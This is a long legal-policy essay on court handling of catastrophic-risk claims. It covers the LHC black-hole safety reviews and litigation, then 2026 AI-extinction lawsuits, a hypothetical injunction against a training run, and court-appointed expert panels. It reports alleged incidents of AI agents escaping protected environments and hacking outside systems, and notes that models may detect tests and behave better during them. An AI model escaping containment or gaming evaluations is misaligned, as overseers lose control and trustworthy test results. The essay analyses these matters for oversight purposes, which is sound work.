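Mangano worked for CERN, which had already approved a visiting post for Giddings. Johnson says it would be a scandal if a drug company relied on a safety assessment by its own employees and a scientist it was about to host. The reviewers' colleagues had a stake too. Particle physicists remembered that many of them had lost their jobs when Congress canceled a giant collider in Texas in 1993, after spending $2 billion on it.

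The conclusions also grew stronger as they moved up through CERN. Giddings and Mangano found "no risk of any significance whatsoever". The 2008 review said the black holes presented "no conceivable danger". A CERN committee then said that the work excluded "any possibility" of danger. It cited the Sun as evidence, although Giddings and Mangano had explained why ordinary stars were not adequate evidence.

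Physicists replied that they and their children live on Earth too. The peer-reviewed journal *Physical Review D* published Giddings and Mangano's paper, and professional bodies in the United States and Britain endorsed the review. The safety argument also rests largely on stars that astronomers outside CERN can observe. The reviewers deserve some credit, since two scientists with ties to CERN showed that the Earth's survival was not sufficient proof of safety.

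In a later article, *Uncertain Risk, Science Experiments, and the Courts* (2021), Johnson cites Ellis's remark that the reviews were "a foregone conclusion" as a sign that CERN had started from the answer it wanted. But Ellis also said in that remark that every new worry came back to the cosmic-ray argument and that people had a right to expect CERN to demonstrate its case, so he apparently meant that the evidence was overwhelming. Still, a safety reviewer should be looking for exceptions to the cosmic-ray argument.

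Johnson has a better answer to the point about the physicists' children. He argues that people who would never knowingly destroy the world might still accept a higher risk than others would for the sake of their experiments. His evidence is the 1999 review of the Long Island collider, which calculated that the risk of a strangelet disaster was below 1 in 5,000 on one set of assumptions and called this a comfortable margin. Johnson overstates the case when he says the reviewers were comfortable with a 1-in-5,000 risk, because the figure was an upper limit, not an estimate, though it was still a strange limit to find comforting. After Adrian Kent, a Cambridge physicist, pointed this out, the reviewers lowered the limit to 1 in 50,000 and stopped saying what level of risk was acceptable.

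Ellis told colleagues in 2008 that the way to end the argument was to get the LHC working. But running it could refute only the faster scenarios. Otto Rössler, a chaos theorist who opposed the project, calculated that the Earth might be destroyed a little over five years after the first full-energy collisions. The LHC has run close to full energy since 2015, so his prediction looks wrong. The Earth's survival so far is not evidence against a black hole that would take 300,000 years to destroy it.

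### Why the usual legal tests break down

Courts can sometimes stop an activity because it might kill people, even when the odds are low. Johnson's best example is a 1946 case about a Kentucky coal company whose mining threatened to cause landslides above a railroad. The trial judge refused an injunction because a slide would have to hit at exactly the wrong moment to kill anyone. The appeals court reversed, writing that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". But the trial judge had found that the ground would probably slip, so the danger was an ordinary one and only the timing was in doubt.

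The first difficulty is the test for a preliminary injunction. Under one version, a plaintiff must raise "serious questions" and show that denying the injunction would clearly cause more hardship than granting it. Human extinction outweighs any delay to an experiment, so the judge only has to decide whether the plaintiff has raised serious questions. A judge without training in physics might have ten days to prepare for that hearing. Shortly after Gillmor's ruling, the Supreme Court made injunctions harder to obtain by holding in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* that irreparable harm must be likely, not just possible. Read literally, this requirement defeats any claim about a one-in-a-million catastrophe, however good the evidence for that probability.

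Johnson thinks screening expert testimony under *Daubert* works no better. Judges ask whether a theory can be tested, but the direct test is the experiment the plaintiffs want to stop. They also ask whether other scientists accept the theory, but the scientists in this field have a stake in the answer. Johnson considers a third factor, peer review, indecisive because physicists discussed the critics' papers online even though journals had not published them.

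He gives up on *Daubert* too quickly. If cosmic rays make stable, fast-growing black holes, certain white dwarfs should not exist, and astronomers can safely check whether they do. A field's agreement is weaker evidence when its own project is on trial, but it is still evidence.

Cost-benefit analysis is the third tool to fail. Under Judge Learned Hand's formula for negligence, someone should take a precaution when its burden is less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss (B < PL). If the loss of humanity is infinite, any probability above zero makes the expected loss infinite. The formula would then justify any precaution against a one-in-a-trillion risk, or against a risk a trillion times smaller.

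Judge Richard Posner avoided this problem in a 2004 book by giving extinction a price. He valued the Long Island collider's benefits at $2.1 billion and its costs at $1.7 billion. He put the chance of disaster at 1 in a million over ten years, and the loss at $500 trillion after discounting:

$2.1 billion − $1.7 billion − (1/1,000,000 × $500 trillion) = −$100 million

By this calculation, the collider was not worth running, but the result depends mostly on the assumptions of the person doing the calculation. When Johnson raised the benefits to $3 billion and lowered the loss to $180 trillion, which he considered equally reasonable guesses, he got a net gain of $1.1 billion. He then valued each of six billion lives at $5 million, a common figure in economics, and the loss became $30 quadrillion. When he counted future years of life until the Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable, the loss came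 to $3.87 septillion.

### Eight expected deaths, or many more

Counting lives avoids putting a price on them, but the difficulty remains. If an experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of killing all 8 billion people now alive, the expected number of deaths is 8. A judge might accept eight expected deaths for an important project, as societies do for dams and highways.

The answer changes if people who have not been born yet also count. It changes again if the experts who calculated the probability may have made a mistake. Johnson takes this second point from three Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, who split the risk into two parts:

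P(disaster) = P(argument sound) × P(disaster if sound) + P(argument flawed) × P(disaster if flawed)

Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the safety argument is flawed, and a 1-in-10,000 chance of disaster if it is. The risk of disaster from a flawed argument is then 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the risk that the experts calculated. The table assumes a steady population of 8 billion and a lifespan of 80 years.

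| What the calculation includes | Expected lives lost |
|---|---|
| A one-in-a-billion risk to people alive now | 8 |
| The same risk, counting people born over the next million years | About 100,000 |
| The same risk, counting people born over the next five billion years | About 500 million |
| People alive now, with the possible flaw in the safety argument | About 800 |

The chance that a safety argument contains a mistake nearly always exceeds one in a billion, but this does not show that the risk of disaster does too, because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. The philosophers noted that journals retract at least 6.3 of every 100,000 papers in a large life-sciences database. If the LHC safety argument were equally likely to be flawed, the possible mistake would add more than a one-in-a-billion risk only if the chance of disaster given a flawed argument were above about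 1 in 63,000. Nobody knows what that chance is for the LHC.

According to Johnson, Mangano once spoke of probabilities below 1 in 10⁴⁰. A judge can learn almost nothing from a figure that small, because the chance of a mistake in the reasoning behind it is so much larger. A judge could learn more from several independent safety arguments, because all of them would have to fail for the collider to be dangerous. CERN's committee described the work on stars as an additional layer of safety on top of the evaporation argument, while Johnson sees a retreat from one argument to the next. Both views are partly right, since Unruh's doubts weakened the evaporation argument without refuting it.

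### Judging the reviewers instead of the physics

Johnson proposes that judges stop trying to decide who is right about black holes and ask how far they can trust the people offering reassurance. Judges already assess whether witnesses are careful and honest, and they can order a laboratory to hand over emails and make its scientists testify under oath. He would have them examine four things:

- **The theory.** A new or fast-changing theory deserves less confidence. The main argument for the safety of colliders changed twice in nine years.
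- **The work.** Judges should consider how many untested assumptions an argument needs and where its data came from. The data on five of the eight white dwarfs came from a single paper. In a 1954 nuclear test, scientists wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not add to the explosion. They expected five megatons and got fifteen.
- **Institutional pressure.** Deadlines, money already spent and loyalty to colleagues can make honest people dismiss a warning. Investigators blamed NASA's culture as much as the loose foam for the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*.
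- **Conflicts of interest.** Judges should ask who employs the reviewers and what would happen to a physicist who spoke out.

Johnson's 2021 article lists fraud as a separate item. After a first pass through the list, he thought things looked "unpromising for CERN", though he took no position on whether a judge should stop the LHC. He considered a disaster very unlikely.

One objection to Johnson's test is that it would let any alarming claim halt research. Johnson shares this worry and warns that courts could become puppets of frivolous objectors if they stopped every experiment they could not understand, but his test does little to prevent it. Most ambitious experiments involve new theory, untested assumptions, a lot of money and experts who know each other. A project could do badly on all four counts and still be safe, because a conflict of interest makes a reassurance less reliable but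 does not make a black hole more likely. Johnson also applies the test to CERN but hardly at all to its critics.

The test would work better as a second step. A plaintiff would first have to describe a specific way the disaster could happen and find a qualified scientist willing to defend it under questioning. Plaga might have met that requirement, but someone who merely said that physicists do not know everything would not. The judge could also choose a milder order than a ban, such as an outside review. Plaga only wanted CERN to raise the collider's energy gradually.

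### Who could serve as a neutral expert?

Johnson doubts that a court could find disinterested particle physicists. About half of the world's particle physicists take part in CERN's research, and the rest are closely connected to them, so finding someone outside this network "might prove impossible." In his 2009 article he also advises against hiring experts to search the data for errors, since no expert could be counted on to find them all. He mentions two physicists' proposals for more independent reviews. Kent wanted experts with no stake in an experiment to debate it well in advance, after everyone had agreed on an acceptable level of risk. Francesco Calogero suggested two teams, one to assess the danger objectively and the other to try to prove that the experiment was dangerous.

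Independent experts are scarce, but less so than Johnson suggests. The decisive part of CERN's case concerned old stars and cosmic rays, which astronomers study without the LHC. Under Rule 706, a judge could have appointed a specialist in white dwarfs, a cosmic-ray physicist and a statistician, and let the parties question them about any ties to CERN. Arthur Kantrowitz likewise wanted to staff his science court with experts from neighboring fields.

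Such a panel could say whether Plaga's point about smaller black holes needed an answer, which takes a physicist's knowledge. With Johnson's method, a judge studying CERN's conduct can learn only that nobody answered it. The judge could still use Johnson's questions to decide how much to trust the panel.

The physicist Tony Rothman has suggested an international tribunal with impartial panels. This would address CERN's immunity in Switzerland and France, where the collider sits, which no American judge can remove. But CERN's member states would have to give the tribunal power over a laboratory they pay for, and the tribunal would still have to find impartial panelists. CERN's treaties with both countries already require it to provide some way of settling private disputes, such as arbitration. When Johnson wrote in 2009, none of the LHC's opponents appeared to have tried this, and he thought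 it might be pointless because CERN would control the procedure.

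## Extinction risk from AI in court, and how a panel would fare

Treaties kept opponents of CERN's collider from suing the laboratory. The American companies building the most advanced AI have no such protection, and several of their executives have warned that the technology could destroy humanity. Judges have not yet examined that danger. In the best-known AI trial so far, the judge excluded the subject because the lawsuit was about something else. Federal judges also dismissed two complaints about the risk itself before hearing any evidence.

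### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and contributed $38 million in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He later sued the company, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman, accusing them of turning a charity into a business for their own gain. The trial began in Oakland on April 27, 2026, before Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers. Musk wanted OpenAI to become a nonprofit again, Altman and Brockman to leave, and more than $130 billion to go to the company's foundation, according to Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation, and Other AI Developments* (2026).

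Musk testified that he had wanted a counterweight to Google and had feared that AI "could also kill everyone". That explained his motives, but his claims were for breach of a charitable trust and unjust enrichment, so jurors had to decide what OpenAI's leaders had promised and whether they had done it. The leaders could have broken a promise to develop AI safely even if AI turned out to be harmless.

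Musk's lawyers hired Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, as a party expert at $5,000 an hour. OpenAI asked the judge to exclude him. In a filing quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court*, the company called him a "prominent AI doomer" and his views "speculative" and "alarmist". Altman and Russell had signed the same public warning about extinction.

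On April 30, before the jurors came in, Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers that Russell could not discuss extinction or catastrophe. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo protested that "we all could die because of AI." She answered that this was not a trial on the safety risks of AI and that she would not let it get sidetracked, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026). She also pointed out that Musk was building a company in the same field despite the risks he described. She said a federal court might one day hold a trial on whether AI had damaged humanity.

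Those reasons concern relevance. A judge can exclude sound evidence if it has no bearing on the claims or would distract the jury from them. To exclude Russell's views as bad science, Gonzalez Rogers would have had to examine whether his methods supported his conclusions. She said he could testify to "the risks I've found credible", which hints that she doubted some of the others, but she did not give those doubts as her reason that morning. OpenAI's lawyers had attacked the quality of Russell's views, and she did not address that criticism in her explanation. Another judge therefore could not cite her explanation as a finding that testimony about extinction is unreliable.

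Russell still told the jury about dangers including discrimination, job losses, misinformation and chatbot users who develop psychosis. He also described a "winner take all" race toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that surpasses people at many tasks, and said the race itself threatened humanity (SecurityWeek's *Worries About AI’s Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial*).

On May 18, after three weeks of testimony, nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Fortune reported that the limit was three years. The jury was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict the same day and said that a substantial amount of evidence supported it. Musk vowed to appeal. Because of the time limit, the jury never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reported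 that the jury also did not decide a separate claim that Microsoft had helped.

### Lawsuits over the danger itself

In May 2025 Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer living in Hawaii, sued OpenAI in the same federal court that had dismissed the collider case. He represented himself and asked for an order keeping the company's products out of the state until it adopted better safety measures. In Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, he explained that he wanted OpenAI to keep its earlier promises, such as devoting 20 percent of its computing resources to safety research. He had spent two years trying to get state legislators to regulate AI, but his proposals had failed early.

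The judge dismissed the case on September 17, 2025, for lack of standing. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025) gives three reasons:

- Hunt's injuries were too speculative. The judge quoted his complaint and put the words "could", "may" and "potential" in italics.
- He had not shown that the risks would affect him differently from anyone else in Hawaii. His expertise in AI safety did not give him a personal stake.
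- An order against OpenAI would not solve the problem, because other companies with comparable systems could go on operating in the state.

The harms the judge quoted were mostly economic and cultural, such as lost jobs and damage to the Hawaiian language, so the ruling contains little about extinction. The second reason is the main concern for a case about extinction, because if judges applied it strictly, no private person could sue over a threat to everyone. The Ninth Circuit had not adopted this argument in the collider case. The Supreme Court held in *FEC v. Akins* (1998) that a concrete harm can count even when many people share it, so a better-prepared plaintiff might overcome this objection.

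The Hawaii judge also quoted *Cousart v. OpenAI*, a 2024 case in which a San Francisco federal judge dismissed a complaint about AI's risks to humanity and told the plaintiffs they were in "a court of law, not a town hall meeting." The Hawaii judge let Hunt revise most of his claims. By October 9 he had filed an amended complaint and a new request to stop the use of AI in the state, and the judge ordered OpenAI to respond (Mealey's, *Judge Wants OpenAI’s Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (2025)).

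In 2026 the plaintiffs with the broadest demands went to state courts, where the federal rules on standing do not apply. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June, mainly over harm to children. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reported that on September 28 the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked the judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. The state's lawyers cited break-ins by OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) and argued that the company's leaders had asked the government "to tie them to the mast." In October eight more states sued OpenAI, seeking an order against self-improving models unless the company can ensure that the models share human values.

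In reply to Florida's motion, OpenAI said that it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, and that safety policy should cover the whole industry. The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

The most ambitious lawsuit was filed in San Francisco on November 12. Four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business under California's Unfair Competition Law. They want a judge to bar the companies from developing or deploying anything more capable than the companies' best systems on that day. They also want to keep AI systems from directing research into more capable ones, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026).

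The nonprofits rely heavily on executives' warnings. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they quote Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world". Hunt used the same line but admitted that Altman was probably joking. The nonprofits also cite Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly", an outcome that could include disasters that leave most people alive. A company usually cannot exclude its own executive's statement as hearsay, so a judge may well see these remarks. They show that the companies knew of a danger, but a chief executive's guess is poor evidence of how large the danger is.

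The incidents are better evidence because a court can investigate events that have already happened. The nonprofits allege that in July hundreds of agents escaped from protected environments inside OpenAI and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI took days to notice. The collider's opponents had no past incident to cite.

The nonprofits say they have standing to sue because they had to divert resources from other work to deal with AI (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). That argument is weak in federal court, because the Supreme Court held in 2024 that an organization cannot create standing by spending money to oppose a defendant's conduct. But California's highest court accepted a similar argument under the state's Unfair Competition Law in 2023.

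### A hypothetical injunction against a training run

In a hypothetical case, a company announces that in three weeks it will start four months of training on a model that it expects to do most of its AI research. A state asks a federal judge for a preliminary injunction to stop the training.

The state first needs a federal claim. Hunt could bring Hawaii-law claims in federal court because he and OpenAI were citizens of different states, but a state does not count as a citizen under that rule. The state's best option may be federal public nuisance law. In *Georgia v. Tennessee Copper* (1907), the Supreme Court let Georgia sue to stop smelter fumes from crossing its border. But the Court held in *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011) that a federal statute on the same subject displaces this kind of claim. Congress has passed no comparable statute for advanced AI, so the claim might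 survive. But it would be a novel use of the doctrine, and the appeals court in the Reserve Mining case was unwilling to extend it even to asbestos fibers.

To establish standing, the state should start with attacks on its own computers. The nonprofits' list of incidents includes an agent's attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library. An attack on a state's systems injures the state itself, but the state would also have to show that the new model was likely to cause more attacks. To answer the point about rivals, it could sue several developers at once or show that this developer is far ahead of the others.

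A bigger difficulty is that *Winter* requires irreparable harm to be likely. The state would fail that test even if every member of a neutral panel put the chance of extinction at 5 percent.

The state could meet the test with a smaller but probable harm, such as further break-ins at public agencies. It could then bring up the chance of catastrophe when the judge weighs the hardships on each side and the public interest, because severity counts for more at that stage. The company would reply that an order should fit the harm the state has proved, and that the remedy for break-ins is better security. This is a good reply, and to overcome it the state would need evidence that the company cannot secure the new model.

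### What a panel could and could not answer

The judge might put four questions to a panel:

1. What can the company's best existing model do in tests of hacking, biological weapons work and AI research, and how accurately have such tests predicted the abilities of the next model?
2. How often have the safeguards failed when skilled people tried to defeat them, and would the tests have revealed rare failures?
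3. What probabilities do qualified experts give for a catastrophe, and why do they disagree?
4. Could other qualified scientists responsibly disagree with the panel's answers?

The first question covers existing models because the model in dispute does not exist yet. Testers chosen by each side could run the same tests on the same model, as with the fiber counts in the Reserve Mining case. If their scores differed as widely as those counts did, the judge would know not to rely on one company's figures.

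A statistician could help most with the second question. If a safeguard holds in all of *n* independent tests, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 percent confidence. For 3,000 tests without an escape:

3 / 3,000 = 1 in 1,000

If the company then ran a million agents a day under the same conditions, as many as 1,000 could escape each day without contradicting the test results. The escape rate may also be higher in real use, because models can sometimes detect a test and behave better during it. A company could truthfully tell the judge that its safeguard had never failed, and a judge without a statistician might be more reassured than the tests justify.

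On the third question, the panel could report other people's estimates without endorsing any of them. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, the median researcher gave a 5 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance, depending on how the question was worded. In a 2022 forecasting tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI specialist put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent. The median superforecaster, someone with a record of accurate short-term predictions, put it at 0.38 percent.

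Both sets of figures predate today's models. Nobody can check them against past extinctions, and averaging them doesn't solve that problem. The reasons for the disagreement would be more useful to a judge than the figures. If the pessimists expect AI systems to resist correction and the optimists don't, the panel can look for tests that bear on that point.

The panel could not tell the judge how much risk is acceptable. Two scientists might agree that a training run has a 1-in-1,000 chance of ending in disaster and still disagree about whether to allow it, because one cares more about the diseases AI might cure or the danger of a foreign rival building the system first. An AI panel should give the kind of advice that Arnold Brown gave as a physician only if the judge asks for it, and should label it as a value judgment.

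### Choosing the experts and getting them inside

Rule 706 would be the right authority for appointing the panel. A technical adviser could start sooner but would advise the judge in private, which is especially risky when the judge decides the facts without a jury. A special master could manage the confidential documents but, after the Lessig ruling, could not decide whether the training is dangerous.

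The judge could appoint a specialist in testing AI models, a computer security engineer and a statistician who studies rare failures, plus a biologist if the state alleges a risk of biological weapons. They should confer before reporting, so that the judge does not just count votes from experts in different fields.

Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid in AI. Many of the people who understand the largest models best have worked for the companies that make them and may own shares. An expert tied to a rival also has a conflict, since the rival gains if the training stops. University researchers may depend on developers for grants, computing time or special access to models, and the disclosure form should cover all three. Other experts have taken public positions on the risk. Russell would fail the test that the implant panel's selectors used, as would any scientist who has publicly dismissed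 the risk.

A judge who excluded everyone with an opinion about extinction would lose much of the field. The judge would do better to be strict about financial ties and more tolerant of published views, at least for the first two questions, where someone else can repeat the tests. The judge could use Johnson's questions about institutional pressure to decide how far to trust the company's own safety reports.

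Pay could also cause trouble. If four experts each worked 20 hours a week for 17 weeks at Russell's rate, the bill would be

4 × 20 × 17 × $5,000 = $6.8 million

The four Oregon implant advisers and the search for them cost $76,000. Under Rule 706 the judge sets reasonable pay, which could be far below Russell's, but good experts may then decline. A large AI company could afford either amount, so the judge could order it to pay most of the bill.

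The experts would need the model, the records of earlier incidents, and the company's plans for the new training run. A competitor or a hostile government would want these too. Courts already protect trade secrets with confidentiality orders. But Google took longer to send its technical committee a draft access agreement than this training run would last, so the judge should attach a standard agreement to the appointment order and let the experts work on the company's premises.

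Both sides' lawyers must still be able to question the experts about what they saw. The judge could close the courtroom for that questioning and publish a version of the report without the secrets. Details that would help someone build a weapon should also stay out of the public version, even though omitting them makes it harder for outside scientists to find mistakes.

### How much AI changes while a panel works

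METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, tracks progress with a measure called the time horizon. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. In November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, on tasks that mostly involve software. The best public models had reached 27 hours on its newer tasks. If that pace held, the growth over a panel's lifetime would be

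growth = 2^(months / 3.6)

The table applies this formula to the time that court-appointed experts have taken or thought they needed.

| Time | Example | Doublings | Growth | Time horizon, starting at 27 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 days | Dr. Santi's patent report | 0.3 | 1.25 times | 34 hours |
| 4 months | Oregon implant advisers | 1.1 | 2.2 times | 58 hours |
| 1 year | What most national implant panelists thought they needed | 3.3 | 10 times | 270 hours |
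| 2 years | *Soldo v. Sandoz* experts | 6.7 | 100 times | 2,700 hours |
| 3 years | National implant panel | 10 | 1,000 times | 28,000 hours |

The last figure is about 14 years of full-time human work. It assumes that the trend continues for three more years, which is not certain. A thousandfold increase in the time horizon also does not mean a thousandfold increase in danger, because safeguards may improve too. But even one year at this pace would leave a panel describing a model with a tenth of the time horizon of the newest ones. Scientists studying silicone implants did not have this problem, because the implants stayed much the same during their research.

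Four months is a reasonable limit for the first report, though the model would still have changed by then. The panel could give the judge a preliminary answer after 35 days, like Santi's report, and then update its work every few months. Test scores would go out of date with the next model, but a finding that the company had run too few tests to detect rare failures would stay true until it ran more.

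The judge would also have to decide whether training could continue while the panel worked. A temporary restraining order issued without notice to the company lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can normally extend it once for the same period, but even the preliminary report would take longer than those four or so weeks. The company might agree to wait longer, especially if it had already paused, as OpenAI said it had in Florida. Otherwise the judge would have to rule on the injunction before the panel finished, and allow either side to ask for the ruling to be reconsidered afterward.

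An order to stop training completely would be simple to write but costly if the state were wrong. Federal rules normally require whoever gets a preliminary injunction to post security for the other side's losses. They exempt the federal government but not the states, although judges have some discretion over the amount. Competitors would also keep working, so a long halt at one company might only change who trained the first model of this kind.

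A narrower order might let training go ahead on these conditions:

- The company keeps the model off the internet and pauses at set points so that outside testers can examine it.
- It does not use the model for its own AI research until the panel has reported.
- It reports any escape to the judge within a day.
- Training stops if the model passes a threshold that the panel has defined in advance.

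A ban on releasing the model to the public would not be enough, because the agents that escaped in July were still internal to OpenAI when they escaped. Inspectors would also have to be ready on the first day. If they started as slowly as the Google committee did, half of this training run would be over before they were ready.

This narrower order would fail if the model broke out of its isolation during training, before the test at the next pause. The panel would have to estimate how likely that was. If it had no good basis for an estimate, the judge would again have to choose which mistake to risk.

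### Could a court use an existing panel?

Recruiting scientists for the national implant panel took six months. Several international groups already study the risks of advanced AI, which might save a court some of that time.

**The EU's scientific panel.** The European Union's AI Act provides for a panel of independent experts to advise the regulators who enforce it. The panel can have up to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms and must be independent of AI developers. It can send the EU's AI Office a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU.

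The UN General Assembly appointed 40 experts to its scientific panel on AI in February 2026 for three-year terms. They serve in a personal capacity and write annual reports that summarize research without recommending policies. The United States voted against the appointments.

The International AI Safety Report reviews research without recommending policies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, which came out in February 2026.

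None of these groups was set up to answer questions from an American judge. The EU's panel comes closest to what the court needs, because it can warn regulators about a particular model. But its members have a duty to the AI Office and may learn secrets there that they cannot share. A US judge also generally could not force a scientist living abroad to testify.

The reports would be easier to use than the groups. An expert witness could rely on the International AI Safety Report, and a judge hearing an urgent request can consider material that might not be admissible at a trial. But the lawyers could not cross-examine the report, and the company would point out that Bengio has publicly warned about extinction. The report also summarizes the field, so it cannot be used to determine whether one company's safeguards work. The second edition was ten months old by early December 2026, and at the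 pace METR has measured, time horizons would have grown about sevenfold since it came out.

The groups could still help with recruitment. Their members have already gone through some screening, and their organizers know who else is qualified. A judge could ask the groups for names and then screen the candidates with the court's own conflict-of-interest form, as judges did with the Duke and AAAS lists. That could cut the search from months to weeks if someone in the court system kept the results up to date between cases.

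### Should judges leave this to legislatures?

Apart from disputing Hunt's standing, OpenAI mainly argued that the courts were the wrong branch of government to resolve his complaints. According to MLex's *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025), the company said a court could not do so without "subjectively balancing competing society-wide policy interests". The Hawaii judge did not rule on this argument.

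OpenAI has a serious point, because how much risk to accept for faster medical research or to stay ahead of China is a political choice, and voters cannot remove a federal judge who makes it badly. A legislature can also set one rule for every developer and pay for permanent inspectors, while a judge can usually bind only the companies in the case. The eight states are suing OpenAI in courts across the country, so one judge might allow something that another forbids.

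A company would also quote *American Electric Power*, in which Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that federal judges may not "convene groups of experts for advice" as an agency can. Taken literally, that is hard to reconcile with Rule 706 or with Judge Pointer's implant panel. She was explaining why an agency should set limits on greenhouse gases, and her argument is persuasive for that kind of decision. A panel appointed for one lawsuit is a poor substitute for an agency that can collect data from the whole industry and change its rules every year.

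The plaintiffs reply that no legislature has done the job. Congress has not regulated advanced AI. The September 2026 White House accord, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed, asks companies to get outside safety checks but sets no timetable or penalty. Companies that try to slow down together may also be sued. A separate lawsuit accuses four AI companies of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), citing CBS News. Courts have also stopped dangerous nuisances for centuries without waiting for a statute on each new one.

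Congress's inaction doesn't authorize a judge to write national AI policy, but it weakens the argument for dismissing a state's case when the state can show a specific and probable harm. The judge could address that harm with a temporary order that sets conditions, and let elected officials decide whether anyone should build such systems. The risk is that repeated temporary orders make the court the regulator without anyone deciding that it should be, as would happen if a judge stopped every major training run for four months.

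Passing a law would not keep the subject out of court either. Colorado adopted an AI law aimed mainly at discrimination, and Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026 to block it. The US Justice Department asked to join the case. Within three weeks of the lawsuit, a magistrate judge barred the state from enforcing the law until the court ruled on xAI's request for an injunction.

Congress may act soon. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill in September to ban superintelligence permanently. The Democrats who won control of Congress in November have also stressed the need to regulate AI. A statute could settle the hardest question for judges, how much risk is too much, or name an agency to decide it. If an agency decided, a court would review its reasons, as the D.C. Circuit did with leaded gasoline.
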